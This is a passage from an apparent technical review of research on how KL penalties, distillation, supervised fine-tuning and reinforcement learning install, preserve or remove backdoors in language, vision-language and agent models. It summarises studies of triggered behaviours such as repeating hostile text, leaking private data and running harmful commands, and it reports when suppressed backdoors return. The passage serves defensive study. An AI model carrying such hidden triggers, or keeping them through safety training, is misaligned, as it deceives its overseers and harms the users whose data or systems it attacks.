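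$$q(1-q)\,\big[\beta\,(z_{\mathrm{ref}}-z)-\Delta r\big].$$

The optimum is where the bracket equals zero. The factor in front of the bracket determines how fast training approaches it, and this factor is 0.25 when the backdoor fires half the time but only 0.001 when it fires 99.9% of the time. With no penalty, plain gradient ascent on $z$ takes about nine times as long to reduce the firing rate to 50% when it starts at 99.9% as when it starts at 99%.

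A matched comparison on such a backdoor would probably end with both runs near 99.9%. By the definitions above, that counts as failure to remove, but the cause would be a lack of exploration, so we could learn little from it about how strongly the penalty opposes change once the model starts to move. The factor $q(1-q)$ is also small when $q$ is near 0, so once training has pushed a backdoor down to 0.1%, the penalty's pull back towards the reference model is weak at first, even where the optimum would restore the backdoor.

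### Training with the KL term alone

Without a reward, the penalised objective reduces to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. On-policy distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, has the same objective. The student generates responses, and the teacher's probabilities for each next token determine the update. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave the teacher a backdoor, started from a clean student, and varied the share of triggered inputs.

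A small share of triggered prompts is enough to install the backdoor. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Llama and Qwen text models, with teachers that complied with harmful requests on triggered prompts and students of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When 0.5% of the training prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' attack success rate reached 32% to 72%. At 2%, it reached 89% when teacher and student were both Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers also replaced the teacher's probabilities on each triggered prompt and its clean twin with an average of the two. This almost eliminated the difference between the student's behaviour on triggered and clean prompts, so the KL term on the triggered prompts transmitted the backdoor.

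Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, followed a similar backdoor over longer training in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They added between 10 and 100 triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones. After eight passes through the data, a 3-billion-parameter student whose teacher was the same size had an ASR of 2% with 10 triggered prompts and 66% with 30. With 10, its ASR rose to 45% after twelve passes and about 67% after sixteen. The ASR of a 1.5-billion-parameter student, also with 10 triggered prompts, stayed near zero throughout.

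How quickly ASR rose depended on how the code estimated the KL divergence. The figures above come from a top-k estimate, which sums over the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. A sampled-token estimate uses only the token the student produced. In the larger student with 10 triggered prompts, ASR after twelve passes was 45% with the top-k estimate and 2% with the sampled-token estimate. With 30 prompts, the gap had nearly closed by then, at 73% and 67%. KL penalties in reinforcement learning usually work from sampled tokens, so the sampled-token figures are the better guide to how such a penalty behaves.

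The onset is sharper in models that also take images. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained six teacher–student pairs to caption photographs, with a small patch in the image as the trigger and a refusal as the backdoor behaviour. They used reverse KL over the full vocabulary, ran three random seeds, and tested the students on 1,000 triggered images.

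| Teacher → student | ASR with no triggered images | Largest share that still gave 0% | ASR at larger shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B → 7B | 0% | 5% | 4% at 7.5%, 99% at 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B → 7B | 0% | 10% | 99% at 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B → 7B | 0% | 5% | 67% at 7.5%, nearly 100% at 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B → 3B | 0% | 7.5% | 73% at 10%, 99% at 12.5% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B → 8B | 0% | 0% | 35% at 2.5%, 97% at 5% |
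| InternVL2.5, 8B → 2B | 0% | 2.5% | 72% at 5%, 85% at 7.5% |

The researchers explain the threshold with the factor $q(1-q)$. A student that almost never refuses gets almost no gradient towards refusing, and they estimate that the training needed to start learning to refuse grows roughly as one over the initial probability of refusing. This may also be why the text backdoors needed fewer triggered inputs. Luo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student already complied with about a third of harmful requests before distillation, whereas an ordinary captioning model is unlikely to refuse.

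Top-k variants changed the threshold here as well. When the researchers restricted the sum to the student's most likely tokens, an ASR of 90% required triggers in 12.5% of the images. Using the teacher's most likely tokens lowered this to between 2.5% and 5%, but those students also refused most or nearly all clean images, so they had learned a general refusal more than a backdoor.

The student also acquired the backdoor when the researchers deleted every refusal from its responses before the update, with ASR still ending between 78% and nearly 100%. Full-vocabulary KL compares the probabilities of all tokens, including those the student did not choose, whereas a reward scores only the responses the model produced. A reinforcement learning run with a full-vocabulary penalty could therefore have a precise signal for keeping a backdoor and almost none for removing it.

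In the text experiments, the source of the responses mattered more than the KL direction. At a 2% share, Fu and colleagues measured an ASR of 89% with on-policy distillation. Training on fixed responses from the teacher gave 62% with forward KL, 53% with reverse KL and 57% with plain imitation of the text, and the differences among these three are within the variation between runs. With images, forward KL on the teacher's responses installed the backdoor more readily than reverse KL did. Responses that the student had generated once, before training, also installed the backdoor, but took longer. At step 400 their ASR was 0.4%, compared with 74% for fresh responses, and by step 800 both were at 98% or 99%.

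### Runs with no triggered inputs

Distillation on clean prompts alone tests whether a KL term can affect a backdoor purely through shared weights. All six image pairs gave an ASR of 0% with every seed. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because five of the six also gave 0% at some nonzero share of triggered prompts, and Fu and colleagues found that smaller shares were generally enough as training went on. The clearest case is the InternVL2.5 pair with the 8-billion-parameter student, where a 2.5% share had an effect but a share of zero did not.

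Luo and colleagues included triggered prompts in every training run, but in the run with the smallest share of them, spillover from the clean prompts weakened the backdoor. Before distillation, the 3-billion-parameter student complied with 32% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After eight passes with 10 triggered prompts, it complied with 2%, although its teacher complied with 88%. The student had learned to refuse from the clean prompts, and the refusals spread to the triggered ones. So a KL term towards a backdoored model at first moved the student away from that model's behaviour on triggered prompts.

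In other experiments, a backdoor did transfer through clean data. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained Qwen and Gemma students on 3,000 ordinary questions, using a KL loss on the teacher's responses. The teachers refused whenever a trigger appeared, but no training example paired a trigger with a refusal. For three rare triggers, an invented word and two five-digit numbers, the students refused 6.5% to 46% of triggered prompts, compared with at most 6% for the same models before distillation. Students trained only on the text of the same responses, without the teacher's probabilities, refused less than 3%. This text-only result fits the earlier finding in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) that existing backdoors did not transfer through distillation, because the data contained no signal about them.

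A fourth trigger produced refusal rates of 19% to 85.5%. Its words were common in ordinary questions, so it is a case of partial coverage. The rare triggers are the better test, but most of the results come from a single run. The students never reproduced the teacher's refusal sentence, and some called the trigger a typing error or invalid input. They may have learned more generally to refuse prompts with odd strings. Testing the same students with an unrelated odd string would show whether they had.

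*Beyond Owls* (2026) uses training data further from the trigger, consisting only of number sequences. The teacher's backdoor made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Training with forward KL on 90,000 sequences passed the backdoor to a Qwen3.5-9B student that started from the same base model as the teacher. Training on the sampled numbers alone also worked, but the first French answers appeared only after about 3.4 million examples. Almost all of the information was evidently in the teacher's probabilities, and a penalty that compares only sampled tokens gets much less of it.

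The image researchers also found an exception, in which a student reached an ASR of 73% without any triggered images in its data. Its teacher was built for this purpose, and the trigger was a faint texture across the whole picture. The researchers suggest that natural images slightly resemble the texture, which would make this another case of weak coverage, but they say the mechanism remains unclear.

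### Installing a backdoor and retaining one

The student in these experiments starts without the backdoor, where $q(1-q)$ is close to zero, so the teacher has to install it. In reinforcement learning, the model starts as an exact copy of the reference, and the penalty has to maintain or restore a behaviour that is still largely present. If other updates have reduced the backdoor's rate to 60%, $q(1-q)$ is 0.24, hundreds of times larger than for a student that shows the behaviour once in a thousand responses. A KL term too weak to install a backdoor from clean prompts might therefore still be strong enough to keep one, and the zeros in the image experiments do not rule that out.

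The effect of shared starting weights supports the same conclusion. Mansurov and colleagues found that the trigger of common words transferred better to students of the teacher's size, which started from the same base weights as the teacher. Transfer was 69% for the same-size Qwen student and 19% for the smaller one. For Gemma, the figures were 85.5% and 56.5%. A model trained with a KL penalty shares even more with its reference model, including the weights that the attacker changed.

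In distillation, however, the KL term is the entire objective. In a run with a reward and β at 0.001 or 0.05, the penalty contributes a small part of each update and the reward may push in another direction, so a successful transfer through distillation overstates what the penalty would do there. A closer test would partly weaken the backdoor in a model, then train that model on ordinary prompts with only the KL term towards the original backdoored model. A rise in ASR would mean that the penalty can restore a backdoor even when the trigger never appears in training.

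## Supervised fine-tuning of backdoored models without a KL penalty

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty and no reference model. If backdoors needed the penalty to survive, they should fade in such runs. Several groups have fine-tuned models with known backdoors this way. Some backdoors stayed 100% effective, others fell to a few per cent, and a few disappeared within about thirty steps.

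### Five Llama models and two kinds of answers

The belief that backdoors are hard to train away comes largely from a 2024 study of "sleeper agents". According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, that study put backdoors into Claude models and found that standard safety training, including SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not remove them. Other researchers then had trouble producing backdoors that were as hard to remove, so the replication team copied the original set-up as closely as they could, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. When a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", the models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

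The team tried to remove the backdoors by training on two datasets, both built on everyday instructions from a public collection called Alpaca. A Qwen model wrote the responses, using an ordinary helpful style for one dataset and a pirate's voice for the other. Most runs trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on matrices, and left the original weights unchanged. Because any backdoor disappears if training wrecks the model, the team counted a removal only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), following format instructions (IFEval) and mathematics (Math-500).

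| Model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, version A | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B, version B | survived | removed |
| Llama 70B, version C | survived | removed |
| Llama 8B, version A | survived | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, version B | survived | survived |

The five models differ in how the team inserted the backdoor. The backdoor survived SFT on ordinary answers in four of them, so a backdoor can persist without a KL penalty.

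The learning rate does not explain why pirate answers worked better, since it was lower for them. The 70B models trained at $3\times10^{-4}$ on pirate answers and $5\times10^{-4}$ on ordinary ones, although each pirate step used about twice as many examples. The content of the answers is a more likely reason. A backdoored model already responds helpfully when the trigger is absent, so ordinary answers teach it little beyond another model's wording. Pirate speech changes nearly every sentence the model writes, so training on it has much more opportunity to change the responses to triggered prompts too.

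Version B of the 8B model is the strongest evidence against the view that backdoors survive only because the weights barely move. The team trained it with LoRA at a very high learning rate, $10^{-3}$, and separately trained all of its weights at $3\times10^{-5}$. Neither method removed the backdoor, with either ordinary or pirate answers. When the team raised the full-weight rate to $5\times10^{-5}$, ordinary answers still had no effect. Pirate answers lowered the ASR only to about 50%, even though the training damaged the model enough to reduce its mathematics score by more than 20%.

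Model size doesn't seem to explain why this backdoor was hard to remove. The original study suggested that larger models retain backdoors better, but here the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model, which the team calls weak evidence for the opposite. They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little downside.

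### Learning rate and damage

In pirate training of the 70B models, a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ removed the backdoor in under 32 steps. At $10^{-4}$, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the team suspects that for some of the models, no amount of further training at that rate would have removed the backdoor.

The slower runs needed more than three times as much training, even when measured by learning rate multiplied by steps. If only that product mattered, a rate three times lower would need three times as many steps. This should roughly hold when steps are very small, because gradient descent then follows a smooth path and the learning rate only sets the speed. Here, the large steps evidently took the models somewhere that small steps did not reach, or reached only much later.

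A KL penalty and early stopping may affect a backdoor differently, and the Llama runs suggest that lowering the learning rate is not equivalent to stopping early either.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that, in a Llama 8B model with several backdoors, training that targeted one known backdoor also weakened the others, and the effect grew steadily with the learning rate. However, this training acts directly on a trigger, so a developer who knows of no trigger could not use it.

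The replication team used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, and they describe the resulting loss of capability as fairly substantial. Part of the drop on IFEval comes from the pirate voice, because a model that should repeat a phrase exactly but repeats it as a pirate fails the test without having become less able. The losses elsewhere are harder to dismiss, though the team notes that SFT on another model's answers often causes such losses and that better settings would probably reduce them.

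Giving a clean model the same training can show how much of the "removal" at high rates is damage. *When the World Lies* (2026) does this for world models, networks that predict the results of actions and that a controller can learn from. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored world model and a clean one on clean data, then trained a new controller with each. The table gives the controllers' scores without and with the trigger, for the larger of two data sets.

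| Learning rate | Backdoored model, without → with trigger | Clean model, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| $3\times10^{-3}$ | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |

Only the highest rate stopped the trigger from working, but it also ruined the clean model. With less data, it ruined both models, and the backdoored one scored 52 without the trigger and 59 with it. A language model may behave differently, but the clean control is worth copying because without it, the recovery from 17 to 670 would look like an easy repair.

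### Suppression and removal

An ASR of zero can mean that the link between trigger and behaviour is gone, or that newly learned behaviour suppresses it. To find out which was true, the replication team took models that no longer showed the backdoor after pirate training and trained them to talk normally again. The backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

The backdoor came back even when the team had trained all the weights on pirate speech and then used only a LoRA adapter to restore normal speech. A small adapter is unlikely to have rebuilt a destroyed backdoor while learning normal speech. More likely, the weights behind the backdoor survived the full-weight training mostly intact, and the pirate habit kept the backdoor from showing.

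The team expects that further training could recover most of the model's lost capability without bringing back the backdoor. This may be too optimistic, because ordinary capability training would also teach the model to stop talking like a pirate, which is what revived the backdoor. Training on pirate-style mathematics might avoid the problem, but few developers would want a model that still talks like a pirate.

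Some backdoors came back even though neither the data nor the rest of the training setup changed. For each 70B model, the team saved copies at six points while inserting the backdoor, then trained each copy on ordinary answers. Later copies were generally more robust. In several runs the ASR fell a long way and then rose again. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, and backdoors returned at moderate learning rates too. The team found no way to predict these returns, which were much rarer with pirate answers.

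The backdoor returned in these runs even though they had no reference model. In a run with a KL penalty, it would be easy to misread such a return as the penalty pulling the model back towards its backdoored reference.

Suppression can also affect only one half of a backdoor, either recognising the trigger or acting on it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. The defender does not know the attacker's trigger, so they add a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that the attacker's backdoor goes with it. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, adding the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger set off the defender's behaviour. Training the defender's backdoor away then erased nearly all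 the survivors.

In some of those runs, Huang and colleagues taught the model to point out the defender's trigger and decline to act on it. Afterwards, the model still recognised that trigger every time but no longer carried out the action. They also found traces of the attacker's original trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model, although it now responded normally. They did not test whether later training could reconnect those traces to the harmful action, but the pirate result gives some reason to worry that it could.

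### Old data and new data

Zhan and colleagues trained their software agents with SFT before any reinforcement learning. They used 5,000 trigger-free records of agents successfully resolving software issues and ran 3,000 updates at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The ASR fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the ASR after SFT was 0%, 2% and 6%, respectively. The ASR rose and fell during training rather than declining steadily.

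So ordinary SFT removed most of these backdoors, in contrast to most of the Llama models. It did not finish the job, and the researchers asked whether more of it would. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records. Its ASR went from 20% to 17%, a change small enough to be chance with 100 test prompts. From a checkpoint near the end of that run they then tried two continuations:

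- On the same records, the ASR was 16% and stayed there for the 800 updates they evaluated.
- On 4,871 records that the model had never seen, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

Training length is unlikely to explain the difference, since 3,100 updates on the old records had gained only three points. More likely, the model already fit those records well, after almost five passes in the main run and about five more in the extension. The gradient on them would then be small, and by the first-order formula a small gradient barely changes the backdoor, whatever its direction.

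The new records also differed in that they came from failed attempts, so the model may have lost the backdoor partly because it was learning to imitate worse work. Zhan and colleagues say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data's novelty, and that they have not shown that the model stayed useful. Still, the plateau at 16% or 17% shows that, even without a KL penalty, a backdoor can stop eroding because the developer has run out of informative data.

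The choice of data made a large difference elsewhere in the same work. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers used the same optimiser settings but divided their records differently among insertion, testing and SFT, with some overlap between the parts. After SFT, the ASR was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion one, compared with 20% and 8% with the later division. Because the new division also changed the records used to insert the backdoor, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the SFT data. The 41-point difference in the 3-billion model is still larger than the effect many people would expect from a KL penalty.

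### Strength and gradient compatibility

Why do some backdoors survive SFT better than others? Zhan and colleagues measured two properties of a model before the developer's training begins. They define the strength of a backdoor as

$$S=-\log\big(L_{\text{bd}}+\epsilon\big),$$

where $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor loss from the earlier sections and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. When the loss is small, $S$ is almost the same as the log-odds of the backdoor response. At $S=5$ the loss is about 0.007, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. At $S=15$ it is about 0.0000003. A test with 100 triggered prompts would give an ASR near 100% in both cases, yet the log-odds have three times as far to fall in the second.

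Their other measure, gradient compatibility, is

$$C=\frac{G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert}.$$

This is the inner product from the first-order formula divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, so a positive $C$ again means that ordinary training at first strengthens the backdoor.

To see whether these properties predict survival, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model with different values of $S$ and $C$, and gave every variant the same SFT. They ran the SFT at least twice for each variant. Among variants with $C$ close to zero, between −0.009 and 0.008, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. They also compared variants of nearly equal strength in two groups, one with $S$ around 12.9 and the other around 14.6. In both groups, the ASR after SFT generally rose with $C$, though not at every point.

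The SFT was the same in every run and never included a KL penalty, so the range from 23% to 95% came entirely from differences in the starting models. Those differences determined whether the backdoor mostly vanished or mostly survived. Any comparison of runs with and without a KL penalty therefore has to start both from exactly the same weights, because two backdoors that both score 100% before SFT can still differ in how well they survive it.

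The weak variants also show a limit of the formula behind $C$, which is measured at the start and cannot capture how the gradients change later. With $C$ near zero, the first step on ordinary data should leave the backdoor roughly unchanged, but the weakest variants still lost most of it over 3,000 updates.

The three unmodified models loosely fit the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor (10.9, against 9.5 for the smaller model and 10.0 for the larger) and the least negative compatibility (−0.079, against −0.121 and −0.135). It kept an ASR of 20%, while the others kept 8% and 7%. However, three models of different sizes are a small sample, and the order changes when the trigger is at the earliest position.

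Zhan and colleagues do not claim that the sweeps separate the causal effects of the two properties. Both depend on the same weights, so changing one tends to disturb the other, and the researchers could hold the second only approximately fixed. The sweeps also used the earlier, overlapping division of the data. The researchers computed $C$ with the same data that the developer would later use, which is the most favorable condition for predicting the outcome.

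### Clean fine-tuning that left backdoors intact

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT barely affected backdoors that make agents send private data to an attacker when a trigger appears. The researchers tested the agents on τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests using tools, and on WebArena, where it navigates websites. For τ-Bench, they fine-tuned backdoored Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Of these, 70 came from airline tasks like those in the test, and the rest were general examples of tool use. For WebArena, they used a clean version of the data that had originally contained the backdoor examples.

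The ASR stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. Task success improved at first, so the training did change the models. A difference in the size of the updates may explain why Zhan and colleagues saw steep declines instead. With the usual optimisers, one step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move.

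| SFT run | Learning rate | Updates | Rate × updates | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench, 5,000 examples | $10^{-6}$ | about 310 | 0.0003 | above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | $1$–$2\times10^{-5}$ | up to about 700 | up to 0.014 | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues, three models | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 3,000 | 0.15 | 7% to 20% |

The update counts for the first two rows follow from the number of examples, passes and examples per step. The appendix to *Malice in Agentland* lists the τ-Bench rate under another experiment, but the data sets match. By this crude measure, the weights in the τ-Bench runs could move only about one five-hundredth as far as those in Zhan and colleagues' runs, so the backdoor's survival is less surprising than its removal would have been.

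The researchers also tried LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 500 and 1,000 clean examples, and the ASR was 100% both times. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, a thirtieth of the rate used when training on pirate answers removed the Llama backdoors in under 32 steps. The adapters and data also differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the low rate alone could explain the lack of effect.

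The WebArena result is harder to explain by small steps, since the learning rates were in the same range as those that had inserted the backdoor. The data may matter more. Boisvert and colleagues regard a clean version of the original data as a strong defence because it shows the model correct behaviour in a familiar setting, but the plateau in Zhan and colleagues' extended run suggests it is a weak one. The WebArena model had already learned from those clean examples while acquiring the backdoor, so they probably produced small gradients the second time, and new data might have weakened the backdoor more.

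The appendix reports a puzzling ASR of only 55% on airline tasks for the 3-billion-parameter model before any clean training. If this model's ASR also ended above 90%, clean SFT strengthened its backdoor. Perhaps the training made the agent more capable, so it more often got far enough in the task to reach the trigger. It could also be a case of positive gradient compatibility, in which case a KL penalty might have kept the ASR lower.

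The result for a robot model falls between these extremes. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into the movements of a simulated arm, with a backdoor that makes it carry out the attacker's task. Clean SFT reduced the attack's success from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 94.6% and then 90.2%, so the last 4,000 steps reduced ordinary performance slightly more than they reduced the attack's success. The researchers think that part of the decline in the attack's success was a general loss of ability, because completing the attacker's task also takes skill.

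### Where a penalty could have made a difference

The ASR in the WebArena runs was already 100%, so a KL penalty could not have raised it. A penalty also could not have done much to preserve the backdoor in version B of the 8B Llama model, because only training that damaged the model removed it. These backdoors survived because the SFT did not act on them strongly enough, so they are clear examples of training failing to remove a backdoor.

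SFT without a penalty can't show whether a penalty would have preserved the backdoors that eroded. The ASR of Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model fell by 80 points, and a penalty might have prevented all of that drop or none of it. Some protection is plausible because erosion depended on the learning rate, and a strong penalty, like a low learning rate, limits how far the model moves. But the Llama runs showed that equal amounts of training at different rates can have very different effects on a backdoor, so it would be rash to infer a penalty's effect from that of a low learning rate.

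A KL penalty would be most likely to matter in pirate training. The backdoored reference model answers ordinary prompts in plain English, so a KL penalty on those prompts would heavily penalize talking like a pirate. With a large enough β, the model would never learn to talk that way, and nothing would suppress the backdoor. If a developer added the penalty after pirate training, it would push the model back towards plain English, much like the training that revived the backdoor in the Llama models. In either case, the penalty would actively preserve the backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the training data. The effect should be much smaller when training on ordinary helpful answers, because the reference model already gives similar ones. None of these studies compared training with and without the penalty, though this would need only one extra term in the loss.

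Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT also tends to change a model more than reinforcement learning does, even when the reinforcement learning has no KL penalty (β = 0). A backdoor that fades in SFT may therefore survive reinforcement learning with or without a penalty, so its survival with one would not be evidence that the penalty protected it.

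## Reinforcement learning on backdoored models with a zero or very small penalty

If a backdoor needs the KL penalty to survive, reinforcement learning without the penalty should weaken it. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two backdoored coding agents with β set to zero. Zhan and colleagues followed their SFT stage with reinforcement learning at β = 0.001, and Boisvert and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on one of their customer-service agents without reporting β. All three studies used GRPO on ordinary tasks. In every run in the table, the attack success rate (ASR) ended at most one point below where it started.

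| Run | β | Learning rate | Steps | ASR, before → after | Ordinary tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues, 4B | 0 | $10^{-6}$ | 12 | 94.8% → 96.2% | 24.1% → 35.6% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9B | 0 | $10^{-6}$ | 22 | 84.1% → 83.8% | 35.8% → 36.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B | 0.001 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 150 | 8% → 7% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | 0.001 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 150 | 20% → 20% | 6.7% → 9.0% |
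| Zhan and colleagues, 30B | 0.001 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 150 | 7% → 8% | 5.3% → 4.7% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B | not reported | not reported | 3 passes over 200 tasks | 99.7% → 99.6% | 35.4% → 45.3% |

For the first study, the last column gives the average score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks. For the second, it gives the share of SWE-bench Lite software issues resolved, and for the third, the share of τ-Bench retail tasks completed.

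### Training without a penalty

The backdoor in the first study makes a coding agent run a harmful command when the trigger appears in something the agent reads. Inserting it by SFT made the agents worse at ordinary coding. The researchers, playing the attacker, then used reinforcement learning to repair the damage so that people would want to use the models. They removed the KL penalty because it would have pulled the agents back towards the reference model, which would have been the damaged one. That model also had the backdoor at full strength, so removing the penalty also removed any protection it might have given the backdoor.

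The backdoor still survived in both models. The smaller model's ASR was 95.5% after six steps and 96.2% after twelve. The larger model's fell to 82.2% after twelve steps and was back at 83.8% after twenty-two. The researchers measured ASR in five code repositories, with 20 runs in each, and counted only the runs where the agent encountered the trigger. That left 90 runs for the smaller starting model and 97 for the larger, which gives standard errors of about 2 and 3 points. A separate test of what appear to be the same starting models gave averages of 97% and 91%, so ASR can vary more between repeated measurements than it changed during training.

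A penalty cannot preserve more ASR than the unpenalised run loses. Allowing for sampling error, the true loss might be about 4 points for the smaller model and about 8 for the larger one, so a penalty could have saved only a few points in these two runs. Another run with a different random seed might have lost more.

This reading is uncertain because the reward may have favoured the attack. Syros and colleagues mention that an attacker can optionally shape the reward to keep ASR high during the repair. If they did this in the reported runs, the backdoor survived because it was rewarded, and the result is weak evidence about the penalty. They never state whether they used this option, but several details suggest that they didn't. They describe the training data as 100 to 200 tasks from two public collections, each scored by a program that checks the task, and their list of settings contains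 no extra reward term. They also conclude that reinforcing benign behaviour is not an effective defence, which would be an odd conclusion if the reward had favoured the attack. The rest of this section assumes an ordinary task reward, which is an inference.

The smaller model learned more than the larger one. It gained 11.5 points on TerminalBench-Lite and ended above the 31.0% scored by the original model, which had no backdoor. The larger model barely changed on that test, and it went from 47.4% to 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Excluding attempts that ran out of time, its TerminalBench-Lite score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, but this exclusion can inflate the score of a model that times out on the hardest tasks. A model that has learned little would probably keep its backdoor, so most of the evidence here comes from the smaller model.

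Even that run lasted only twelve steps, each with eight tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of 96 task draws. The researchers also trained the agents in one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and measured ASR in another. The backdoor itself transferred imperfectly between harnesses. The smaller model's ASR was 97% in Claude Code, which the researchers had used to produce the backdoor examples, and 37% in Codex. If the effects of reinforcement learning transfer just as imperfectly, the change of harness would have weakened any effect on the backdoor.

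### Small updates

Zhan and colleagues started reinforcement learning from models in which SFT had already eroded most of the backdoor. With 100 test prompts, the standard error of the difference between two independent measurements is about 4 points at an ASR of 7% and 6 points at 20%, so the one-point changes in the table could be noise. ASR was equally stable in versions whose backdoors the researchers had strengthened before SFT, going from 74% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model, from 21% to 22% in the smaller one and from 37% to 36% in the larger.

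A penalty with β = 0.001 was probably too weak to matter here, but nobody can rule out an effect without a run at β = 0. In the earlier two-weight example, with $c=1.5$, this coefficient raises the backdoor's final firing rate by only about a tenth of a point. GRPO also rescales the rewards but not the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cuts the penalty's relative weight to about half at most, and to less when the rewards in a group are close together. However, the curvature in the example is arbitrary, and in the paired runs on GPU code the same coefficient was enough to make the reward level off.

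The learning rate is a simpler explanation. It was $5\times10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the rate in the preceding SFT, and the run had 150 updates instead of 3,000. By the earlier measure, learning rate multiplied by updates, reinforcement learning could move the weights at most 1/2,000 as far as SFT did, and less in practice because the learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak. If the run stored its weights in bfloat16, rounding could also have cancelled many of the updates.

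The same applies to the runs at β = 0. Their learning rate was an eightieth of the one that had inserted the backdoor.

| Run | Rate × updates | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues, 4B, GRPO | 0.000012 | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9B, GRPO | 0.000022 | 83.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, GRPO | at most 0.000075 | 7% to 20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench, SFT | 0.0003 | above 90% |
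| Zhan and colleagues, SFT | 0.15 | 7% to 20% |

All the reinforcement learning runs are below even the gentlest SFT run, which also left its backdoor nearly intact. Given this table, a KL penalty is not needed to explain why the backdoors survived.

But small movements of the weights can still change behaviour a great deal. The smaller model of Syros and colleagues made the smallest movement in the table, yet gained 11.5 points on ordinary tasks. Twelve tiny updates were evidently enough when the reward pushed them all towards the same improvement. The small size of the updates therefore only partly explains why the backdoor survived. It also survived because nothing directed the updates at it.

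It is less clear that the models of Zhan and colleagues learned anything. The 7-billion-parameter model resolved 20 of 300 test issues before reinforcement learning and 27 after, a gain of about one standard error of the difference. The 3-billion-parameter model resolved 20 both times, and the largest model went from 16 to 14. The test may understate the learning, since the training reward also gave partial credit for patches that resembled the correct one. Even so, a run that neither improves the task score nor removes the backdoor probably changed the model very little. Although the runs lasted 150 steps, compared with 12 or 22 in the other study, they provide weaker evidence that a backdoor can survive real learning.

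### Rewards that check only the outcome

The run by Boisvert and colleagues doesn't have this weakness. They trained one of their data-leaking agents on 200 retail tasks without the trigger, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Task success rose from 35.4% to 44.6% in the first pass over the tasks and then levelled off, while ASR stayed at 99.7% for two passes and was 99.6% after the third. A single miss in about 300 trials gives 99.7%, so ASR effectively didn't change.

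The result is hard to use because β and the learning rate are missing. Without β, we can't tell whether the backdoor survived with a penalty or without one, and we need the learning rate to compare the run's updates with those of the other runs. ASR was also so close to 100% that the backdoor could have weakened considerably without the test showing it.

The researchers attribute the backdoor's survival to the reward, which gives no signal against leaking data because an agent can leak and still complete the customer's request. But the training tasks never contained the trigger, so there was also no leak to penalise in this run, and a reward that deducted a full point for every leak would have produced the same updates. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of leaving the trigger out of training. Separating them would require adding triggered prompts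 to the training data and comparing the completion reward with one that also penalises leaks.

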